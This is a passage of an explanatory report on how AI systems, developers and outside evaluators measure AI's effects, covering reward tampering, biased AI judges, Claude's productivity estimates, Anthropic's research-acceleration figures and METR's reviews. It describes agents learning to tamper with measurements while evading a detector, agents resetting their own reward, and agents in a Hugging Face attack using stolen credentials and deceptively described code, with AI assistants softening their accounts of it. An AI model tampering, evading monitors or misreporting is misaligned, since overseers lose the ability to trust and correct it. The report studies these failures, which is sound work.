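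The detector fired in 98% of episodes when the researchers tested it on an ordinary agent that it had not been trained on. But an agent trained against the detector learned to move each block a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without triggering the detector.

The proof for decoupled approval assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the score of every action the agent might ask about. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings, because an action may raise only its own score. For example, the customer-service agent might send its supervisor an article praising early closure, which might make the supervisor approve of early closure more whenever the agent asked about it. The theory also assumes that approval is accurate. In the experiments, a network trained on the true rewards supplied the scores, but a human supervisor would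 have to judge actions that nobody had carried out.

### Four sources of error

An AI system's figure for its own effects can be wrong because the system lacks information, uses a different concept of the quantity, selects favourable readings, or tampers with the measurement. Any of these can happen without a motive, though selection and tampering often have one.

Ignorance means the system lacks information about an effect. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers trained language-model agents to ask for confirmation before using certain tools. Agents that never saw descriptions of the tools' effects linked the habit to the tools' names and lost much of it when given unfamiliar tools. Ignorance can also lead a system to underrate its effects. The customer-service agent may never learn that its advice solved a problem if the customer left the chat without saying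 so.

A system can also measure the wrong thing accurately. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) imagine an AI system running a chemical plant, with a penalty based on the mass of waste it releases. One reaction produces a small amount of toxic waste and another produces a lot of harmless oxygen. The system picks the toxic reaction because its waste weighs less. Weighing the waste more accurately would lead to the same choice. Changing the size of the penalty would only shut the plant or leave the risk in place, so somebody has to decide that toxicity is what matters.

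Selection can create a false result even when the errors are random. Suppose a developer tries 100 versions of the customer-service agent, each of which truly fixes 70% of faults. The developer's measurements have bell-shaped errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. On average, the best-looking version will score a little over 82%, because random error raised its score the most. Publishing that figure would exaggerate the agent's effect, even though the developer altered no data. An AI agent can exaggerate its effect in much the same way when it compares many actions and reports the measurement for the one that looked best.

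Selecting the states with the highest readings works worse when errors are systematic. Everitt and colleagues point out that the corrupt states in their examples are exactly the ones the agent prefers, which would be very unlikely if corruption were random. They suggest quantilisation, which means choosing at random among states with high readings instead of always taking the highest. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and good states are common, this keeps average regret to about 0.06 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. They connect the method to Goodhart's law because it lets a measure guide an agent while limiting how strongly the agent optimises it.

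Measurement tampering means changing a measure's reading without changing what it is meant to measure. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) distinguish tampering with the function that calculates a reward from tampering with the information the function receives. The customer-service agent would tamper with the function if it edited the code that defines a resolved complaint, and with the information if it talked customers into pressing "solved" while their connections were still down.

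*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) explains that in reinforcement learning theory, the reward mechanism is outside the agent's world, so the agent's actions cannot change it. In practice, the reward is a number in a computer's memory, and an agent working on that computer may be able to change it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves, in a simple case, that if an agent's only goal is to maximize its reward signal and it can set that signal higher than any genuine reward, doing so is always its best action.

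In a small experiment in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), all 20 agents learned to solve a puzzle when they could not reset their own reward signal, but only 4 of 20 did when they had a free action that reset it. The agents used that action dozens of times per episode. According to the paper, this count is weak evidence of deliberate tampering, because an agent can take the action many times by accident in a long, failed episode. The drop in the number of agents that solved the puzzle is better evidence that the shortcut spoiled their learning.

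Tampering can also be accidental. In the apple-gathering world, the agent whose rewards came from outside the simulation gained nothing by moving the blocks, but it still disturbed them in 6% of episodes. An altered reading alone therefore doesn't show that the AI system was trying to deceive anyone. Even an agent that tampers regularly may do so only because its training rewarded tampering, without any representation of the people it misleads.

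### Outside measures and useful self-reports

An external measure, whose data and scoring neither the developer nor the AI system controls, can have the same kinds of error. The outsiders who estimated AI's energy use left out idle machines partly from ignorance. An independent surveyor might ask whether customers were satisfied when a regulator wants to know whether their connections work. A campaign group can also be selective and publish only the worst month's results.

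The AI system can also influence data it doesn't control. Suppose the customer-service agent wrongly tells everyone that their own router is to blame. An independent surveyor then asks the customers whether the broadband company has fixed its fault. They all say yes, because they now believe the company never had one. Nobody has tampered with the survey, but every answer reflects the agent's mistake. Everitt and colleagues note that even with decoupled feedback, an agent can't distinguish a world with no corruption from one where every state is corrupt in a consistent way. In the rule requiring more than 2q vantage points, q is the number that could be wrong, so adding customers who heard the same story doesn't help.

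Evaluators therefore need measurements that can be wrong for different reasons. An engineer's line test, for example, would not depend on what customers believe. It could still be wrong, but not because of the agent's explanation.

A system's own account can also contain information that nobody else has. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) examined language models that stated how confident they were in their answers and faced penalties for mistakes. As the penalties rose, the models did much worse than they would have by acting on their stated confidence. Their statements were more useful than their decisions, so an evaluator who ignored the statements would have lost useful information.

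Whether to trust such a statement depends on how well it matches the outcomes. If the customer-service agent labels some closures doubtful, a surveyor can ring customers from random samples of the doubtful and the confident closures. If the doubtful group has many more unfixed faults, the labels are useful, even if the agent's total is far too high. The surveyor would still have to find customers who never appeared in the log.

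An AI system may also report something that lowers its own score, such as having closed 50 complaints by mistake. That admission is hard to explain by the system selecting favourable readings or tampering to raise its score. But the system might have miscounted, and there may be other mistakes it doesn't know about.

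## How well do AI systems measure themselves and one another?

Developers and outside evaluators already use AI models to score other models' answers, to estimate how much time a product saves, and to read the evidence in an investigation. In theory, a system whose only source of feedback is corrupted can't use that feedback to discover the error. How much this matters in practice depends on the job, because some of a model's answers are much easier to check than others.

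### AI judges and their own answers

An AI judge shows self-preference when it favours its own answers over equally good ones. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) linked this bias to a model's ability to recognise its own text, according to *UDA* (2025). If recognition is part of the cause, hiding which model wrote each answer may not make a judge impartial, because it can still recognise its own style.

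Showing which model wrote each answer also changes the scores. In earlier research that *UDA* cites, large models favoured their own answers when the answers were anonymous. Showing the real names weakened this preference in large models but strengthened it in smaller ones. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) also reports that labels can bias a judge in either direction.

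As *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out, a model may prefer its own answer because that answer is better, which makes self-preference bias hard to measure. Suppose a judge picks its own answer over a rival's in 70% of comparisons. The judge is only slightly biased if careful human readers pick the same model's answer in 65% of them, but badly biased if they pick it in 40%.

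*UDA* compares each judge with other AI judges instead. On ArenaHard, a benchmark for chatbots, the measured bias ranged from −38% to +90%, so some models underrated their own answers. On the paper's own dataset, it ranged from −21% to +56%. An evaluator therefore can't correct for self-preference by subtracting the same amount from every judge's scores. The comparison also can't reveal a bias that all the judges share, such as a preference for long answers.

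AI judges tend to prefer long answers, and some change their choice when the order of the two answers is reversed. An evaluator can test for the second problem by running every comparison in both orders. UK AISI adds that AI judges tend to give higher marks to models from their own family and can favour certain styles or keywords. These biases appear to be systematic, so marking more answers won't average them out. AISI's researchers propose a statistical model that estimates a judge's reliability while using its marks to evaluate another system.

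Less research has gone into reducing the bias than into measuring it, according to *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which explores whether changing the style of the answers or the judge's later training can help.

### Training a judge on experts' decisions

Goldfarb and colleagues try to make AI judges apply human experts' standards. Senior practitioners first assess some AI answers and explain their reasoning, and a small group turns the explanations into written standards. A largely separate pool of experts then uses the standards to label a set of answers. Engineers may not change these labels. They adjust the AI judge until it reproduces the labels as closely as it can, and a person reviews each version. Ordinary code does steps that need no judgement, such as adding up scores.

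The method was tested on AI systems' answers about the news. Two experts rated the answers' neutrality, and their agreement was 0.72 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The AI judge scored 0.86 against the experts' consensus on a different scale, F1, which penalises both false alarms and missed cases and has a maximum of 1. On source quality, its two F1 scores were 0.81 and 0.97. An uncalibrated leading model did worse on every measure of source quality, and rewriting its instructions did not close the gap.

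Because the two scales differ, these figures don't show whether the judge agrees with the experts as closely as the experts agree with each other. The researchers also have a commercial interest in the method. But the figures suggest that a judge can follow a written standard fairly well when humans have already decided many examples. For the invented customer-service agent, those examples would be complaints that trained readers had marked as fixed or unfixed after speaking to the customers.

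### Judges from different companies

A developer could try to avoid self-preference by using another company's model as the judge, but that judge might still make the same mistakes as the model it marks. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) devised a measure of how much two models' mistakes overlap, which they call chance adjusted probabilistic agreement. They adjust for chance because two accurate models will often agree by both being right. They found that AI judges give higher scores to models that are similar to themselves on this measure.

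The cost of shared mistakes is easy to calculate. Suppose the customer-service agent fails to notice a continuing fault with probability a, and an AI judge fails to notice it with probability b. In the model that Ghanem and Al-Bander use, the probability that both miss it is

ab + ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. If each misses 20% of continuing faults and their misses are unrelated, both miss only 4%, so the judge catches four-fifths of the agent's mistakes. If ρ is 0.5, both miss 12%, and the judge catches only two-fifths. If ρ is 1, the judge catches none, although it is just as accurate as before.

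Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. A panel of n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ is worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite research in which nine judges from seven model families carried roughly two independent votes, which by this formula implies an average correlation of about 0.44. At a correlation of 0.5, no panel of any size would be worth more than two independent judges. A unanimous verdict from nine AI judges may therefore add little to an agreement between two.

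Models from different companies can make the same mistakes because they may have been trained on some of the same data or reach the outside world through the same software. For example, if the customer-service agent and a rival company's judge model both read complaints through a database connector that drops customers' follow-up messages, both will count customers as satisfied even if they wrote back to complain again.

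Two systems can also fail together without sharing any parts. Knight and Leveson, whose experiment Ghanem and Al-Bander describe, studied 27 programs written independently to the same specification. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Later theorists explained that some inputs are hard, so separately written programs tend to fail on the same ones. A customer who sarcastically types "great, thanks a lot" after a useless reply could fool almost any AI judge, and some human readers too. A human reader still gives better protection than another AI model, because a human shares none of the software or training, and calling the customer would be better still.

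### Claude's estimates of the time it saves

An AI judge marks something it can read, but an AI system that estimates its own impact must also guess what would have happened without it. In Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), the company's model Claude made this guess for 100,000 conversations on Claude.ai. One prompt asked how many hours a competent professional would need to do the work without AI. Another asked how many minutes the user had spent on it with Claude. Anthropic then calculated

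time saved = 1 − (time with AI / time without AI).

Claude estimated that the tasks would have taken an average of 1.4 hours without AI and that it cut the time by about 80%. Some users took 11 minutes to finish curriculum-planning tasks that Claude estimated would normally take 4.5 hours.

In the first of two tests of the estimates, Anthropic reworded the prompts and compared the answers on 1,800 conversations, getting correlations of 0.89 to 0.93. This shows that Claude was consistent, but its estimates could still all be too high or too low.

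The second test used 1,000 tasks from open-source software projects that had recorded how long the work took. Claude saw only each task's title and description. The rank correlation between its estimates and the actual times was 0.44, compared with 0.50 for the projects' own developers, who knew the code. The gap was larger for the correlation between the logarithms of the times, 0.46 compared with 0.67. Anthropic called Claude's estimates only slightly worse than the developers', which fits the rank correlation better than the log correlation. Giving Claude ten worked examples lowered its rank correlation to 0.39 and raised its log correlation to 0.48.

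Neither correlation would detect a constant exaggeration. If Claude doubled every estimate, both correlations would stay the same, but the estimated time saving would change. Suppose a task takes 45 minutes without AI and 18 minutes with it. The saving is 60%, but if Claude estimates 90 minutes without AI, the saving appears to be 80%. Anthropic found that Claude overestimated more often than it underestimated, and that it guessed too high for short tasks and too low for long ones.

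The software test also didn't cover the other half of the calculation, the time people spend with AI. Claude can't see what a user does after the conversation ends, such as checking the answer, correcting it or coming back to the problem the next day. The prompt asked Claude to consider time spent reviewing its output and, when relevant, running code elsewhere, but Claude had to infer that time from the transcript. Anthropic says the savings probably look larger than they are because Claude can't see this later work.

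If the user with the 90-minute task spends another half-hour checking Claude's work, the task takes 48 minutes in total and the saving falls from 80% to 47%. If the task would have taken only 45 minutes without AI, the user has lost three minutes. A user who would never have attempted the task without Claude hasn't saved any time, though they may have gained something more valuable.

Randomised trials have usually found smaller time savings than Claude's estimate of 80%. Anthropic lists results of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and some trials in which AI made people slower. It suggests that the trials captured work its own method missed, or that they tested older models. The trials also covered narrower sets of tasks, so we can't tell from them exactly how far off Claude's estimate is.

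Anthropic then calculated that universal use of current models over ten years could add 1.8 percentage points to annual US labour productivity growth, roughly doubling it. Claude estimated both the time savings and how workers in each occupation divide their week between tasks, so errors in either set of estimates affect the result. Anthropic presents the calculation as an exercise rather than a prediction.

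People aren't necessarily better than AI systems at measuring AI's impact. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent said that AI tools had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. METR gave reasons to doubt the effect was that large.

METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) follows Anthropic's approach but divides the estimated time without AI by the estimated time with it, so an 80% saving becomes a factor of five. It also faced a new problem because a coding agent can start other agents and send them messages that look as though a person typed them. A check of 100 supposedly human messages from the most advanced user found no obvious mistakes. But as more agents give one another instructions, it will become harder to tell from a transcript how long a person was working.

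### Claude's rating of its own role in research

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI does all of it without a human. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, explains that at AL3 ("collaborates") AI does large chunks of a task under close human direction. At AL4 ("leads") it does most of the task from a general instruction while a human supervises.

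Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic got these figures. The company sampled internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and drew up a list of about 15,000 tasks. It grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, 378 of them at the most detailed. Claude then investigated how people carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude judge assigned the automation levels.

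Separating the judge from the investigator may catch some careless mistakes, but both are Claude. If Claude tends to mistake detailed human direction for light supervision, the investigator may misdescribe a task and the judge may not notice the error. Claude may also have produced some of the records, since about 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time.

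The result depends heavily on where the judge draws the line between AL3 and AL4. If more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above and 26% was at AL4, then at least 64% was at AL3. A slightly looser standard for what counts as leading could move many of those tasks up to AL4, and a stricter one could move some of the 26% down. The rise since February is too large for a few borderline cases to explain, but a change in how the ratings were made could exaggerate or hide part of it.

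We can't tell from self-preference which way the ratings are wrong, since some models underrate themselves. Anthropic's interests are also mixed, because a high figure advertises Claude's abilities but adds to worries that AI companies are losing control of their own research. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work, and Anthropic plans to have embedded evaluators monitor figures like these.

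Those evaluators would also need to ask what the index leaves out. It estimates who does the work, not how fast it gets done. A team in which Claude leads a quarter of the tasks may be working much faster than before or no faster. METR has since assessed the effect on Anthropic's research speed separately.

### AI agents as investigators' assistants

The outside investigators of the attack on Hugging Face had more than 70,000 messages and files that the attacking agents had sent one another, and about 1,300 very long transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They used AI assistants to analyse much of this material. The assistants ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and often managed large teams of other agents, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The attacking agents seemed to be motivated mainly by learning how the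 evaluation would score them.

The assistants produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the assistants' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", as Mother Jones reports.

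The assistants also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were studying. In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, with a description that made the change look harmless. The assistant that summarised the episode did not clearly say that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators asked a second assistant to review the case, but it made the account worse by suggesting that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents had approved the change.

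GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation, since it accounted for about 5% of the attacking agents. METR's investigators saw no case of an assistant lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed. Auditors would not normally rely on a suspect's colleague to summarise evidence they had no time to read.

Better prompts helped somewhat. The investigators thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. But without AI, they could not have done a similar investigation in the time they had, and would have had to leave most of the evidence unread.

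### Scale, cost and private data

The same argument applies to routine measurement. At ten minutes each, reading the 100,000 conversations in Anthropic's study would take one person more than eight years of full-time work. If someone later finds a fault in the first definition, an AI system can also apply a new one to the whole set.

Privacy is another reason to have the system do the measuring. Many users wouldn't want an outside auditor to read their conversations with a chatbot, and Anthropic has used an analysis tool designed to protect their privacy. In a pilot it ran, three outside research groups designed their own studies using such a tool and received only aggregate results, so they could choose the questions without reading the conversations. They still had to trust Anthropic's tool to answer correctly, unless enough users agreed to let people check a sample.

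The results give good support for letting an AI judge score large numbers of cases against a definition that people have written, provided that people also score a random sample. Suppose an AI judge reads 10,000 complaints that the customer-service agent has closed and decides that 9,000 are fixed. An independent team then rings 200 customers from the fixed group and 200 from the unfixed group, chosen at random. It finds that 15% of the first group still have a fault, while 10% of the second do not. The corrected number of fixed complaints is

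9,000 × 0.85 + 1,000 × 0.10 = 7,750.

The true rate is therefore about 77.5% instead of 90%, give or take 4.5 percentage points of sampling error. The team made 400 calls instead of 10,000, and the judge's bias no longer distorts the estimate. The calculation assumes that customers answer the phone and that those who do are like those who don't.

Claude's estimates of time saved are good enough to suggest which kinds of task deserve a proper study, and perhaps to follow changes over time if the same model makes all the estimates. They don't support a headline saving of 80%. To establish a figure like that, someone would need to time people doing similar tasks with and without AI, and count the time they spend checking the results. To check the R&D Automation Index, outside evaluators could rate a random sample of the 15,000 tasks from the original records, without seeing Claude's summaries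 or ratings.

In an investigation, AI assistants are safest for finding evidence. When an assistant points to a suspicious passage, a person can read it in context, but it is much harder to check what the assistant has overlooked. Anthropic's monitoring figures have the same weakness. Its online monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of the decisions its agents made in August, according to Raj, and a separate system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which around 50 reach a human. These figures describe what the monitors caught, and a monitor that missed nearly everything could also block very little.

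Reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts would reveal common failures but probably not rare ones. If one transcript in 10,000 contains an attack, a sample of 400 has about a 96% chance of containing none. Investigators could also hide known attacks among the transcripts and count how many the assistant finds. If it finds only 12 of 20, it is probably missing many real attacks too. Finding all 20 would be encouraging, but real attackers may hide their actions better than the investigators did.

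## How far have developers' figures differed from outside ones?

Only a few cases allow a detailed comparison between a developer's figures and outside ones. Three of the best documented concern the speed of Anthropic's research, the productivity of programmers who use AI, and the effects of Facebook's feed. Nobody has shown that anyone falsified data in these cases. Most of the gaps arose because people measured different quantities, compared different periods or misjudged their own work.

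### AI's effect on Anthropic's research speed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main set of safety commitments, includes a threshold for how much AI speeds up the company's research. *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a blog post about Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, quotes the threshold as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress". According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development by the time it reaches the threshold. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI systems building better AI systems that then do the same.) A small change in the figure for the speedup can therefore change what the company has promised to do.

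According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in the August report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast. METR read the public report and a private version, and found that Anthropic expressed less certainty on this point in the private one. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as concluding that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

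The public version was more confident than the one METR received. Newer data can't explain the difference, because both versions came from Anthropic and described the same period. Anthropic may have removed some of its doubts along with the confidential evidence behind them.

METR also studied the speed of Anthropic's research directly, from 12 August to 29 October. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of evidence, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training efficiency, counts of code, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. The interviews left out especially sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring this kind of speed-up met METR often and did some of the analysis.

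On 5 November METR reported that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based on all the evidence METR had, most of its staff on the project thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

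### Whose index the 1.9 comes from

METR calculated the 1.9 using Anthropic's index and scores. Because Anthropic controlled the data and the scoring, the figure is not an external measure by the strict definition. METR could look at sample tasks and the answers used for marking, which is a useful check but much weaker than running the tests itself.

The index is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score for each model. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test's difficulty and each candidate's ability from the results. This puts models on one scale even if they were run on different benchmarks, as long as enough models were run on the same ones. hugobowne, in *Epoch AI*, explains that Anthropic's version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks,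 mostly internal. Few results link the internal and public data, so scores on the two indexes aren't directly comparable.

A growth rate depends on the early scores as much as the recent ones. Suppose a company's index rose by 10 points a year at first and by 19 points a year later, a 1.9-fold acceleration. If poor testing had hidden some of the early progress, and the true early rate was 13 points a year, the acceleration would be only about 1.5-fold. METR warned that Anthropic's early growth might look unusually low. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, by Chan and Huamani, reports another METR warning, that the acceleration might apply only to tasks that software or a language model can grade. Much research is less clear-cut than those tasks.

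Growth in the index has also sometimes understated growth in real-world effects, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's report. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months.

When METR included all developers' models, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. A company that starts behind its competitors and catches up will show a larger acceleration than the field as a whole, so part of the 1.9 may reflect Anthropic catching up. But METR had this kind of access only at Anthropic. If other companies have strong unreleased models that METR could not include, 1.4 would be too low for the field.

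Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. That date falls near the start of METR's comparison period, so METR's slower rate already includes most of that acceleration. Both findings could be right if progress sped up in 2024 and again in late 2025, but Epoch AI's analysis ends too soon to test the later change.

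### Why the figures for research speed differ

Anthropic had published higher estimates between its August report and METR's assessment. According to Mowshowitz, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the technical report published with the model in September) gave a speed-up of at least 1.5. The card for a later model, Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher mainly because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released.

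| Figure | What it describes | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2 | How much faster AI makes Anthropic's research, as of August | Anthropic, in its public Risk Report |
| 1.7 | Acceleration in Anthropic's benchmark scores, without the newest models | Anthropic, in the Haiku 5.5 system card |
| 1.9 | Acceleration in Anthropic's benchmark scores, with the newest models | METR |
| 1.4 | Acceleration in benchmark scores with all developers' models included | METR |
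| About 2 | Acceleration in Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks, judged from all the evidence | METR |

The gap between 1.7 and 1.9 is small, has a known cause and lies within METR's margin of error, so it isn't evidence that Anthropic's calculation was biased. Timing also explains part of the difference from August. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training one of the unreleased models in July, another in August or September and a third in September or October, so the August report could not have included all of their scores. But timing doesn't explain METR's complaint that the report understated the acceleration already under way.

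The threshold depends on how much of the acceleration AI caused, which is harder to measure than the acceleration itself. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not responsible. Rodriguez adds that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. METR's best guess, with a lot of uncertainty, was that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

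If the pace rose by a factor of 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9, then AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate, which is below the threshold. But Anthropic's threshold refers to the rate before AI assistance, and METR's comparison period runs to October 2025, eight months after Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code. If AI was already helping during that period, its full effect is more than 1.7 times. METR's published figures are therefore compatible with Anthropic being above or below the threshold.

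After reading her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that the company had probably already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Anthropic did not directly contradict her. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". In the same post, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against the policy.

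Outsiders can't work out who is right from the published report because of Anthropic's redactions. The company's interests are also mixed, since a lower figure delays its safety commitments while a higher one may attract investors. It was preparing to sell shares to the public when the report came out.

Not all outsiders had expected a higher figure than Anthropic gave. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. On this evidence, Anthropic's claim of a significant speed-up was closer to METR's later finding than some independent forecasts were. The company's weakest claim, that the speed-up was still below two, was also the one that mattered most for its commitments.

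### Programmers who felt faster than they were

A different kind of gap appears when people estimate AI's effect on their own work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers. The programmers chose 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

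Before starting, they expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterward they believed it had cut that time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

Both figures describe time spent on the same tasks, so the gap means the programmers misjudged how long their work took. They used the product themselves and had no obvious reason to overstate its benefits. They accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions and spent time checking and cleaning up its code. The trial could not establish why they still felt faster.

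The 19% slowdown is an older result, from programmers using early-2025 tools on projects they already knew so well that they had little to learn from an assistant. METR (2026) describes a larger study that began in August 2025, with 10 programmers from the original trial and 47 new ones from a more varied set of projects. As before, the programmers listed their tasks in advance, and METR decided at random when they could use AI.

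This time the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals are consistent with no effect. METR thought the true gains were probably larger, because many participants had held back tasks they did not want to complete without AI. If AI helped most on those tasks, the comparison missed much of the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have made people less willing to work without their usual tools.

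The outside figure in the later study was therefore also biased, and the bias grew as AI improved. Randomisation makes the two groups of tasks comparable, but it provides no information about tasks that never enter the trial.

### Anthropic's staff and the factor of 12

Anthropic's employees have reported much larger gains. In March 2026 the company surveyed 130 of them about Claude Mythos Preview, and their median estimate was that it quadrupled their output. The Decoder reports that Anthropic thought the real figure was somewhat lower. By October, staff who used the company's most capable unreleased model said in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. According to The Indian Express, that was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

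METR considered the October polls very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and because a more productive individual doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. METR had already been wary of Anthropic's surveys when it reviewed the company's February risk report, where it cited earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative answer. Anthropic was expected to correct this, and in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR had no complaint about the corrected presentation but still thought the survey itself needed improving.

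The factor of 12 and METR's factor of about 2 can both be true, because they measure different things. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, five of them spent on people's work and five on waiting for experiments to finish. If staff correctly report that AI makes them 12 times as productive, their five weeks of work shrink to less than half a week. The waiting still takes five weeks, so the project takes about 5.4 weeks and research moves only 1.85 times as fast.

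People may also use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped, such as an extra chart or a tool that saves them a few clicks. They then produce much more without finishing the next model much sooner. Even useful extra work may bring diminishing returns if researchers try their most promising ideas first.

The programmers' misjudgement in the 2025 trial was too small to explain the gap alone. They believed tasks took 20% less time, which would mean working 1.25 times as fast, but they actually worked at about 0.84 times their normal speed. They therefore overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff did the same, their twelvefold gain would really be eightfold, still far above twofold. Nobody knows whether the error stays the same with newer tools, but most of the gap probably comes from the difference between one person's output and the company's progress.

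Counting code avoids the problem of self-assessment but can overstate productivity gains. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021 to 2024. The company called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". AI can produce long-winded code, and if the new code needed twice as many lines to do the same job, the amount of work done would have risen fourfold, not eightfold.

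Kwa (2026), who works at METR, estimated what the eightfold rise would mean for research. He assumed that each line of code was as valuable as before and that the code was no more verbose, and he accounted for coding being only part of a researcher's job. All his economic models then implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Kwa says that others at METR disagree, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no other person did. His estimate is for individual researchers, so it could be right even if Anthropic as a whole had not yet doubled its pace.

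Nobody has checked the factor of 12 with a randomised trial on Anthropic's staff. METR's November report is a good check on the claim that Anthropic's research has sped up, but it can't show how accurately employees judge their own productivity.

### Facebook's feed in the 2020 election

Facebook uses machine learning to rank the posts in each user's feed. Critics had long argued that the ranking spreads misinformation and divides people politically. Around the 2020 American election, the company, now called Meta, worked with outside academics on experiments with real users.

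Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) reported an experiment on Facebook in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* For three months from late September 2020, they gave a random group of consenting users a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first, while the others kept the normal algorithm. More than 23,000 people took part, and a similar experiment on Instagram had more than 21,000.

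Users with the chronological feed spent less time on the platforms. On Facebook they saw less uncivil content, but more political content and about two-thirds more content from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes, including their hostility towards the other party, did not change measurably.

These results were good news for Meta, since its algorithm seemed to protect people from misinformation without making them more polarised. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, said the results added to research finding little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful polarisation. But the experiment compared two feeds for three months, when participants had already used Facebook for years and nearly everyone else still had the normal algorithm, so it couldn't show what the algorithm had done to politics over a decade.

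The academics had more freedom than most contractors. Meta did not pay them, they published their plans before seeing the results, and the outside lead authors had the final say over the papers. But Meta paid the research costs, and its employees handled the raw data.

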